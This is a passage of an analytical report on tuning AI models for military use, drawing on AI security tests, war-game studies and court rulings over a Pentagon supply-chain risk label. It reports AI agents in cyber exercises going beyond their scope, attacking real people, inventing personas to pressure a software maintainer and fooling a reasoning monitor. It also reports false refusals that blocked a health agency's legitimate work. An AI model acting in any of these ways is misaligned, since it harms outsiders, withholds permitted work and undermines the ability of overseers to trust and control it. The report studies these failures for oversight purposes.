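Still, there are good reasons to doubt that the effect would carry over to legitimate military answers. In the harmful training examples, the assistant betrays the person it is helping, which an honest answer to an officer's question about air defences does not do. Betley and colleagues found that the effect went away when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was just as insecure, so the context seems to have mattered more than the content. That is encouraging for a vendor whose training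 examples make it clear that the user is a soldier with a lawful task.

The researchers also trained a model to comply with harmful requests. It accepted many more of them than the code-trained model did, but gave far fewer hostile answers to the unrelated questions. A model can therefore be worse than another at refusing harmful requests yet less prone to harmful behaviour nobody asked for, so a single "safety score" would be a poor way to judge an adjusted model.

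The public model has already learned to avoid helping select targets. If a vendor then rewards it for helping, the model might learn a narrow exception for soldiers, or it might learn that its other limits can be set aside too. The result probably depends on the training examples and what the vendor mixes in with them. Nobody has published the comparison for military data.

Anthropic got a similar result in 2026 when it searched its training data for the source of a different kind of misconduct. In what it calls biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. Anthropic found no single root cause, but adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced the problem. A vendor that dropped some of those exercises because they also taught refusals could therefore make its model more prone to biased reasoning.

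### Agents tested without their classifiers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has run the public tests that come closest to showing how a powerful model works without its outer filters. Developers let AISI switch off the classifiers that normally block hacking so that it can measure the most a model can do. Because the model keeps all its training, these tests provide evidence about removing classifiers but little about training a model to refuse less.

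In July 2026 AISI set AI agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks and gave them access to the real internet. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the task against real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, both in one of its 35 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

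In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had never told the agent to deceive anyone. It found no resulting harm, though it admits that the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases.

AISI does not report any run with the classifiers on, so it is unclear how much difference they would have made. The institute also lists other causes: the agents had open internet access, their instructions did not forbid using it against outsiders, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. Switching off a classifier may let a model act on a tendency it already has, but it doesn't give the model a new one.

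The closest comparison is Anthropic's study of four incidents in its own hacking exercises, in which a configuration error connected models to the real internet although their instructions said they had no access. Anthropic later tested its safeguards and concluded that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. A separate monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would have missed the worst of these, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

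Anthropic was checking its own product, and a check after the event can't show whether an agent blocked by a classifier would give up or try another way in.

Clear instructions restrained one model much more than another. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name almost matched that of its fictional target. When Anthropic replayed key moments from that run, the model kept engaging with the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Stronger hints that its targets were real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

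AISI found the same persistence in its own follow-up. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. The model often attacked even where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the team repeatedly edited the model's summary of its work to state that the target was a real person with no part in the test, and the rate of attacks did not fall. Mythos 5 was the clearest case, but the team saw similar results in models from other companies.

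On 28 September AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra, this time entirely simulated and again with the cyber classifiers off. Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested fewer times, never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as a yes, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a human probably hadn't written the reply.

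AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that anything not on the list was out of bounds. The behaviour fell substantially but did not disappear, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The published accounts of this test also include no run with classifiers on. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks.

OpenAI judged the same model more favourably. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, it counted about half as many serious signs of misconduct from Astra as from Sol, and it says Astra keeps to its authorised scope better. Both results could be right, since ordinary coding rarely gives a model reason to attack anyone. AISI's test is probably the better guide for a military cyber unit, and OpenAI's for staff who write software or reports.

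A model that stops halfway through an operation, as Emil Michael complains one might, can limit the damage when the operation goes wrong. In one of the incidents that Anthropic studied, an internal research model broke into third-party accounts, then stopped once it recognised that the systems were real. In another, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an exercise that had become impossible, but a fault in the test software prevented it from quitting, and it went on to break into other people's machines. Because stopping is a kind of refusal, a vendor that trains a model never to refuse once a mission has started might also train away this behaviour.

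Even these models did not stop reliably. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from just before it stood down, the model stood down again only about 5% of the time. Failing to stop matters more as models get better at hacking. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, in a later AISI exercise without internet access, both models took over a well-defended simulated company network in every run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

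### Crisis simulations

Researchers can also use war games to look for behaviour that nobody requested. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put AI agents in charge of eight invented nations for 14 turns. On each turn, the agents chose from a list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The team compared GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, with four chat models that had received it.

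All five models tended to escalate, and GPT-4-Base was the most violent and unpredictable. It lacked safety training, but it also lacked the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so its results don't show that removing safety training alone makes a model warlike, as people sometimes claim. No armed force would buy a model in that state, and a model adjusted to refuse less keeps most of its training. All five models are also long out of date.

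A more recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), used current models but did not compare them with a model without safety training. Three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played out simulated nuclear crises against one another, and in nearly all of the 21 games at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. These models had their normal safety training, so it evidently didn't keep them from escalating in a game. Neither study can show whether an adjusted version would escalate more, and playing a national leader in a game is quite different from advising a real one.

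### An experiment that would separate the three effects

A vendor could find out most of this by testing four versions of one model: the standard model and the adjusted model, each with its classifiers on and off. A fifth version would get the same amount of extra military training without any attempt to reduce refusals. Comparing it with the adjusted model would show whether a change in behaviour came from reducing refusals or from the extra training. All five would need the same operator instructions and tools.

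| Effect | What each version would face | What the testers would count |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate answers | Soldiers' real questions, plus some with no true answer | Correct and useful answers, confident errors, honest admissions of ignorance |
| Harmful compliance | Requests that are wrong even from a cleared user | Requests fulfilled, sorted by kind |
| Unrequested conduct | Long tasks with tempting targets outside the orders, crisis games, unrelated questions | Out-of-scope actions, escalation, hostile or deceptive replies |

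Military specialists would grade the answers without knowing which version had written them. Each version would also give a confidence level for each answer. If a version gave 90% confidence on 200 answers and only 140 were right, the staff would know not to rely on its confidence levels. The testers would have to score safety refusals separately from admissions of ignorance, because otherwise a model could score worse for admitting that it did not know an answer.

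About 40 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as the one between Sol and Astra (6.3% versus 29.2%). But testers would need about 2,300 runs of each to detect that an adjustment had raised a rare kind of misconduct from 1% to 2%, which is expensive when each task takes hours. A smaller trial that found no difference would be weak evidence that the adjustment had left rare misconduct unchanged.

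Part of the experiment could use existing products. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so running both on the same tasks would give the classifiers-on comparison that AISI's reports lack. The testers would have to record each time Fable passed a request to an older model, or they would mistake that model's good behaviour for an effect of the classifiers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes the same difference in an earlier pair, with Mythos 5 shipping without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5. Comparing such pairs would test only the classifiers. To test the effects of retraining, a vendor would have to provide both the retrained model and the same model without that retraining.

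The hardest problem is that models often write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test, and may behave differently because of it. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions as evidence of a real fault even when a model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 also said this while attacking real people. Good behaviour in a simulation is harder to trust, because the model may behave well only because it has recognised the simulation. Testers would therefore also need to compare the results with records of what the adjusted model did in real use.

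## Who can see what an adjusted model does on a classified network?

On a classified network, the records of what a model did stay with the government and its contractors. Anthropic told a court that it can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude on such networks, while OpenAI told the public that it can verify how the Pentagon uses its models there. Both companies had a motive for their claims, since Anthropic was answering the charge that it might sabotage a military system and OpenAI was defending a contract that critics considered too permissive.

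The table separates what each party can see from what it can change. The row on OpenAI relies on the company's own claims.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as vendor of Claude Gov | What customers choose to report | Nothing in a deployed model; it can offer a replacement |
| OpenAI, as vendor | Results from its classifiers, and whatever its cleared staff may read | Its safety stack; it can also end the contract |
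| Cloud host | How the service is running; access to conversations is not public | Which approved models run, and whether they stay available |
| Contractor that builds the product | Probably how the model fits into the users' work | Operator instructions and connected tools |
| Military user | The request, the reply and the purpose | The wording, and what happens to the answer |
| Pentagon testers | Replies to test prompts before approval | Whether the model goes into service |
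| Pentagon inspector general | Records after the event, unless the secretary objects | Nothing directly; it makes recommendations |
| Congress | What the department reports or committees demand | Laws and budgets |
| The public | Court filings, released papers and leaks | Nothing directly |

### What Anthropic could see

Once Claude runs on a Pentagon system, Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In deployment, Anthropic only provides the model to the department or to a main contractor, and it has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy after that.

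Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block requests or otherwise affect the model. The government or a contractor may therefore have a log of risky prompts that Anthropic can't access. It is unclear who, if anyone, reads it.

Judge Rita Lin treated these facts as undisputed. They come largely from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and nobody independent inspected the system. But the government had a strong incentive to contradict him and didn't. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had claimed in a filing of 17 March that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. His next filing, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. The government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according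 to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A federal appeals court still upheld one of the supply-chain risk designations on other grounds.

Lin's findings conflict with the blogger thezvi's account that the classifiers around Claude Gov could block requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The court record seems to be better evidence. It also gives some support to OpenAI's claim that other labs relied mainly on usage policies in national-security work, at least for safeguards outside the model.

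To change a deployed Claude model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before the Pentagon approves it. This makes it harder for Anthropic to slip an unwanted change into a military system, but it also means Anthropic can't quickly fix a dangerous fault, even one the Pentagon wants fixed.

Anthropic therefore depends on customers to tell it what goes wrong. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. After learning of the problem, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix it. Users are likely to complain about a false refusal but have no reason to complain when they get an answer that the rules forbid, so a vendor in Anthropic's position will hear much more about refusals than about misuse.

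### What vendors knew about the raid and the bombing

Press accounts such as TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* list the January raid on Nicolás Maduro among Claude's military uses. The closest thing to a primary source is another passage in Michael's declaration of 17 March. He said an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had raised questions about the use of Claude in an operation with a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software.

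Lin calls this the "Operation Incident" and does not name the raid. Michael has said elsewhere that Anthropic asked Palantir about the Maduro raid, so he was probably describing the same exchange. If so, Anthropic was trying to learn about a major use of its own model by asking another contractor, as one would expect of a company that can't read the prompts.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop Claude's use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection. The appeals court saw the matter less favourably, and its opinion cites a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas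 operation, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran. The phrase could mean that Claude summarised intelligence about a site that analysts had already chosen, or that Claude proposed the site. To find out which, a vendor would have to ask Central Command or a contractor.

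According to The Intercept, an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike, and he said he did not know. His answer closely fits the court filings. Claude was reportedly in use in the campaign, yet the head of the company that makes it could not rule out that it played a part in the strike, though his answer is not evidence that it did.

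Michael says Anthropic's leaders proposed at a meeting in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. He objected that this would give Anthropic a role in operational decisions. But the arrangement would have had a similar weakness, because Anthropic could not see the prompts and would have known about a sensitive use only if the department chose to call.

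### Can OpenAI verify its red lines?

Anthropic's experience doesn't show what OpenAI can see. Vincent notes that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between the Pentagon's systems. OpenAI says its combination of cloud deployment, classifiers and security-cleared staff will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

Users can't switch off a classifier that OpenAI runs in the cloud, and the classifier could count requests across many users. Mass surveillance through a chatbot would probably produce thousands of requests about named Americans, a pattern that is easier to spot than one unusual question.

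But the classifier covers only OpenAI's models. The Pentagon now deliberately uses several vendors, so an office could use Grok to find a person, Gemini to assess the person's habits and ChatGPT to write the report, and each vendor would see only its own part of the work. A user could also ask an OpenAI model for a program that matches phone records to names, then run it ten million times elsewhere. OpenAI would see only the coding request.

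OpenAI has promised to verify that something does not happen, which is much harder than catching some of the cases where it does. A day without alerts could mean that nobody broke the rules or that the classifier missed the violations. The usual remedy is to have people read a random sample of requests. If reviewers read 3,000 and find no violations, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1% (roughly three divided by the sample size). On a system with 100,000 requests a day, that still allows up to 100 violations a day. To lower the limit to one a day, they would have to read 300,000 requests, or three full days of traffic. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours, and the limit would hold only if reviewers recognised every violation they read.

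The reviewers would also need permission to read the classified material. A security clearance makes a person eligible to see such material, but access normally also requires a need to know. An engineer cleared for one command's work may have no access to a separate special programme. If the engineer found a violation, the executives who could end the contract might not be allowed to read the evidence.

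A contract paper dated 27 February gives a little more detail about these people. The Intercept reports that OpenAI's engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. An engineer there could learn what users do with the answers, which a classifier cannot detect. But the paper describes engineers who help government staff install and use the system, and OpenAI describes its researchers as helping to "improve systems over time". Neither description sounds like an auditor's job, and an engineer who depends on a command's goodwill may be slow to report that command.

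The "System Oversight" section of the same paper is blacked out, and its title is ambiguous. The section could give OpenAI the right to inspect logs, or give the Pentagon the right to oversee OpenAI's system. The released Google and xAI papers have no such section, but they don't include those companies' agreements for classified networks, so its absence isn't evidence that either company accepted less oversight.

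OpenAI could reasonably claim to detect some violations, especially large or repeated ones, but its actual claim goes beyond what the described arrangement could deliver. OpenAI may have access that it can't discuss, but its statement includes no test results, error rates or account of what reviewers can read. The word "independently" also needs care, because OpenAI would be checking a customer whose business it would lose by enforcing the contract.

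### One location query with two purposes

Suppose an officer gives a model a week of phone signals and asks where the phone will probably be at six the next morning. A rescue team might ask this about a kidnapped aid worker, or a targeting cell about a militia commander. If the wording is identical, a classifier given only the request must score both the same.

The rest of a conversation can help show whether a query is for rescue or targeting. As an invented example, take 1,000 conversations that contain the same kind of query, 900 for rescue and 100 for targeting. Half of the targeting conversations also mention the effects of a weapon, as do 1% of the rescue ones, perhaps because the team wants to know what the kidnappers could fire at a helicopter. A classifier that flags any mention of weapon effects would flag 59 conversations, 50 of them about targeting. Most of its flags would be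 correct, but it would miss the other 50 targeting conversations. If the vendor instead blocked every query of this kind, nine out of ten blocked conversations would be for rescue.

Even if the officer was clearly choosing a target, the request wouldn't necessarily cross a red line, because OpenAI's contract allows lawful targeting. It forbids letting the system direct weapons on its own where other rules require human control, and it forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. To apply those limits, the classifier would need information on whether a person will approve the strike and whether the phone belongs to an American. But the approval may happen in other software or in a conversation between two officers, and the owner's nationality may be in a database that the model never receives.

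Operator instructions could state that the users belong to a rescue unit, but the classifier could not verify this. Traffic patterns may be better evidence of how the model is being used. If requests arrive every two seconds all night and each reply goes straight to another program, probably nobody is reading the replies. OpenAI could notice this without understanding the content, and it would then have a good reason to ask the customer what the other program does, which only the customer could answer.

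OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said in September that the company's tools refuse uses that cross its red lines. A trained refusal has the same limitation as a classifier, because the model has only the information in the conversation and from its tools. A model that refused every ambiguous request would frustrate a rescue team, while one trained to refuse less would help more officers whose purposes it could not verify.

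### Testing before a model enters service

Pentagon testers can try a model on realistic tasks and keep it out of service, but they can't observe real use in advance. Shortly after the Pentagon made its July 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, a reporter asked the department's AI office how it had vetted the companies' models. An official replied that the office was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle" and declined to elaborate, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

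Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called this a missed opportunity. He would have liked the office to say plainly that it was working with the companies on testing. He argued that, for operational use, confidence should come from both the vendors' test results and the government's ability to run its own tests.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that proper testing takes much longer than the timescales of the four contracts, and that published results suggested the commercial models would fail the usual standards for critical military systems. She added that the Pentagon had recently halved the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether new equipment works in realistic conditions. She took the cut as a sign of faster adoption without checks that date from the 1980s.

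The later court record contains a partial answer to this criticism. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model for security and evaluate it independently before it is deployed. They give it prompts that imitate real applications, then compare its replies with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. This description also comes from Ramasamy, but the government relied on it in its own argument, which makes it more credible.

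So testing does take place, at least for Claude. The results, the number of prompts, the pass mark and the role of the halved office, if it has one, are not public. The cut to that office would matter less if another part of the department did the work well. But the time available for testing seems to have shrunk. Republic World reports that newer AI suppliers told Reuters it now took less than three months to get onto secret and top-secret networks, down from 18 months or longer. Some of the saving may come from less paperwork, but three months leaves little time for the thousands of long test runs needed to detect rare misconduct.

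The Intercept reports that the vendors' 2025 contracts allow them to receive the Pentagon's benchmark data and briefings on its missions. With these, a vendor could test an adjusted model on tasks much closer to the real ones than those in any public benchmark.

Testers also see more if they have the model's parameters. Shanahan wanted to know whether the companies had shared their models' parameters, because the government "can do a lot more" with them than with access to the model alone. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share them. The Pentagon can get the parameters of open-weight models from suppliers such as Nvidia. Its testers can therefore examine open-weight models most closely, though these are also the models over which developers have the least control after delivery.

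A test result can also go out of date without any change to the model. Khlaaf gave the example of xAI's public Grok praising Hitler, which she attributed to an update to its operator instructions. Claude's parameters stay fixed once it is deployed, as Anthropic told the court, but new instructions or tools could still change how it behaves. To catch such changes, the department would have to retest whenever the surrounding product changed, as well as testing each new model.

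### Who can check the Pentagon?

Only the user sees the request, the reply and the purpose together, and the user's superiors may see much less. An official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. A reader then knows that a model was involved but can't tell which sentences came from it unless the staff keep the conversation and somebody checks it.

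The Pentagon's inspector general can demand those records afterwards, but the Inspector General Act lets the defence secretary stop an audit that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence. The inspector general must then inform Congress. An audit of a model used for targeting would probably need that kind of access.

Congressional committees can demand classified briefings and withhold money, but they need to know what to ask for. The ban on Anthropic suggests that the department may volunteer little. The law required Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, to explain to the committees which less intrusive measures he had considered. Lin found that he sent six identical notices without this explanation, and that Congress did not ask for more. The notices concerned a supplier, not a model's conduct, so they are only a rough guide to what committees would hear about a misused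 model.

Much of what the public knows about access to Claude came out because Anthropic sued. The other vendors have not brought similar cases, so no comparable court record exists for the models that replaced Claude.

### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep most of this hidden. Requests reveal what American forces know and what they plan to do next. A published list of what a classifier flags would teach dishonest users how to word their requests to avoid being flagged. Every vendor employee with access to the logs is another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit. A model trained on secret documents may also reveal their contents in its replies, a danger Khlaaf herself raised, so the Pentagon can't simply lend an adjusted model to a university for testing.

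The department can explain how its oversight works without revealing what must stay secret. When Shanahan ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, he told reporters that he would not discuss anything sensitive, but he thought he owed it to people to talk about testing. The department could likewise publish how many requests its classifiers flagged in a year, how many of those a person read, and which office received the results. A very small programme might have to delay even these figures. The government cited both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality when it blacked out parts of the vendors' contracts, but a company's commercial interests are a weaker reason than military secrecy to hide who checks a military system.

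There is also a fair argument that officials who answer to voters, not a private company, should monitor military operations. That argument justifies keeping vendors away from the prompts only if those officials can read the prompts themselves. An inspector general could start with the risk scores that Claude Gov recorded, if anyone kept them when the Pentagon moved to other models.

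## Do built-in restrictions make a vendor a security risk?

Two federal courts have reached opposite results on whether the Pentagon could treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld another, partly because Anthropic trains its models to decline certain tasks. Every major vendor does that, so the second ruling could affect companies that have no dispute with the Pentagon.

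### Two laws and two designations

Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. According to an account that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's worries about mass surveillance and autonomous warfare "understandable". He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger and the second implied it was essential to national security.

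In a social media post on 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation, and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Emil Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notices under two different laws on 4 March.

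One of the laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from a defence act that Congress passed in 2010 out of concern that global supply chains had exposed military networks to attack. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Before excluding anyone, the secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

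The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, specifically 41 U.S.C. § 4713. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company that receives an exclusion notice under this law has 60 days to challenge it directly in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in each court.

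### How the alleged risk changed

Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic's "unreasonably restrictive terms" gave it an "operational veto", and that this met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. He also warned that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, but did not identify a technical way to do so.

After the government dropped that claim, its lawyers told Lin that real-time access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They said the department feared that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude before delivering it.

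The appeals court relied on a simpler argument. If Anthropic trains a model to decline a task, the model can decline it during an operation without a backdoor, a secret change, or any further action by the company. This is a much better argument than the one in Michael's memo, because trained refusals exist and sometimes block legitimate work.

### Judge Lin's ruling against the first designation

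Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In August she granted summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because the important facts were not in real dispute. Anthropic won four of its five claims, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

On free speech, Lin had to decide whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. In his post, Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael had written that the risk grew when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin did not believe this. In the two years that similar restrictions had been in place, the Pentagon had given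 Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and raised no supply-chain concern.

She also relied on an email that Michael sent to Dario Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying that the two sides were "very close here". The email undermines the charge of sabotage, because it is strange to pursue a contract with a company you believe might poison the software. It does much less to undermine the argument about refusals, since a new contract might have removed the restrictions that caused them.

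On the question of notice, Lin found that Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. She wrote that the Pentagon's assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", which the company could have cleared up if asked. She cited a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about the Chinese company Hesai. The court had held that, except in an emergency, the government must let a company respond before labelling it a security risk.

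Lin read § 3252 as covering "covert acts or hacks", not a supplier's openly stated position on contract terms. She added that many defence IT vendors could hide something harmful in an update, so the possibility did not set Anthropic apart. The process was also defective because Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all commercial dealings with the company.

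The law Lin was applying concerns sabotage, so she did not have to decide whether trained refusals make a model unreliable. The government had pointed to the prompts that Claude refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and she answered that nothing suggested the agency thought the limits were malicious or even careless. That is a good answer to an accusation of sabotage, but it does not settle whether the model is reliable, since an honest mistake can also stop a system.

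### The appeals court's ruling for the second designation

The D.C. Circuit took a different view in April, when it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box".

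Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Rao joined. He noted that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). He also cited the contract dispute over an overseas operation. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, Katsas concluded that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage".

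Anthropic argued that the 2018 law requires malice. The court disagreed because the law also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so in its view the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic later quoted these passages from the majority in a petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

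This reading is very broad, because every developer arranges how its model operates when training it, even if the aim is only to improve the model's French. The designation must still rest on a risk to national security, but courts defer heavily to the executive on that question. On this reading, the main limit on the secretary's power over AI vendors may be his own judgment.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI policy, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. It considered any procedural failings harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning is uncomfortable because it makes an official's failure to listen first easier to excuse the more firmly he has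 made up his mind.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read the statute too broadly. She wrote that a contractor must now agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", and that Congress had not intended this. On her reading, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice.

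Her argument does not depend on Claude being reliable. A judge could share all of Katsas's worries about a defence system that fails to engage and still conclude that Congress had provided other ways to deal with an unsuitable product.

### The strongest case for the Pentagon

Suppose an air-defence unit uses a model to rank incoming aircraft and missiles by threat, and an officer approves every shot. This probably wouldn't violate Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare, because a person makes the decision. But ranking threats looks a lot like target selection, so the model might decline to do it. The officer would then lose time while the threats were approaching, even though nobody had broken the contract or meant any harm.

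The Pentagon could not rule out such a refusal by reading the contract, which doesn't control what the model learned, or by inspecting the model's parameters. If the problem appeared during a war, the fix would have to wait for a replacement model. The CDC case gives some idea of the delay, since the refusals happened in 2025 and Anthropic described the problem as "almost resolved" in an email sent during the contract talks.

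Michael's argument that officials, not companies, should set the limits on military AI applies to training as well as contracts. A trained refusal is, in a sense, a decision a company made months earlier about a situation it could not foresee. It is reasonable to want an accountable official to make that decision instead.

### The strongest case for Anthropic

Unlike saboteurs, who hide what they do, Anthropic told the Pentagon about its two limits, published them and argued about them for months. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. A buyer who knows about a limit can plan around it, keep the product out of certain systems or buy something else.

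Anthropic's case against autonomous warfare was also partly about reliability. People can die when a system fails to fire, but also when it fires on a passenger plane. A vendor that knows its product is unfit for a task would normally be expected to say so.

The Pentagon's behaviour also fits badly with a fear of unreliable software. It gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude while forbidding contractors to use it in their work for the department, a contradiction that Anthropic raised in its first motion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The department could answer that removing a tool overnight, during a war, would have been worse.)

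Finally, the designation may discourage other vendors from adopting safeguards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief to the D.C. Circuit from seventeen former national-security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. They argue that no company can promise to develop products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. The penalty is large enough to deter vendors. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's claim that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business.

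### Is a disclosed refusal a defect?

A truck with a speed limiter set at 90 km/h is not defective if the seller discloses the limiter and it always cuts in at 90. A buyer who needs to drive at 120 should buy a different truck. But if the limiter sometimes cuts in at 50, the truck is unreliable, even though the seller disclosed the limiter.

If the Pentagon had asked Claude to run a fully autonomous weapon and Claude had refused, the department would have got the product Anthropic described, because that use crosses one of the company's two red lines. The refusals the CDC encountered are more like an undisclosed restriction, because nothing in those red lines would have led a health agency to expect them.

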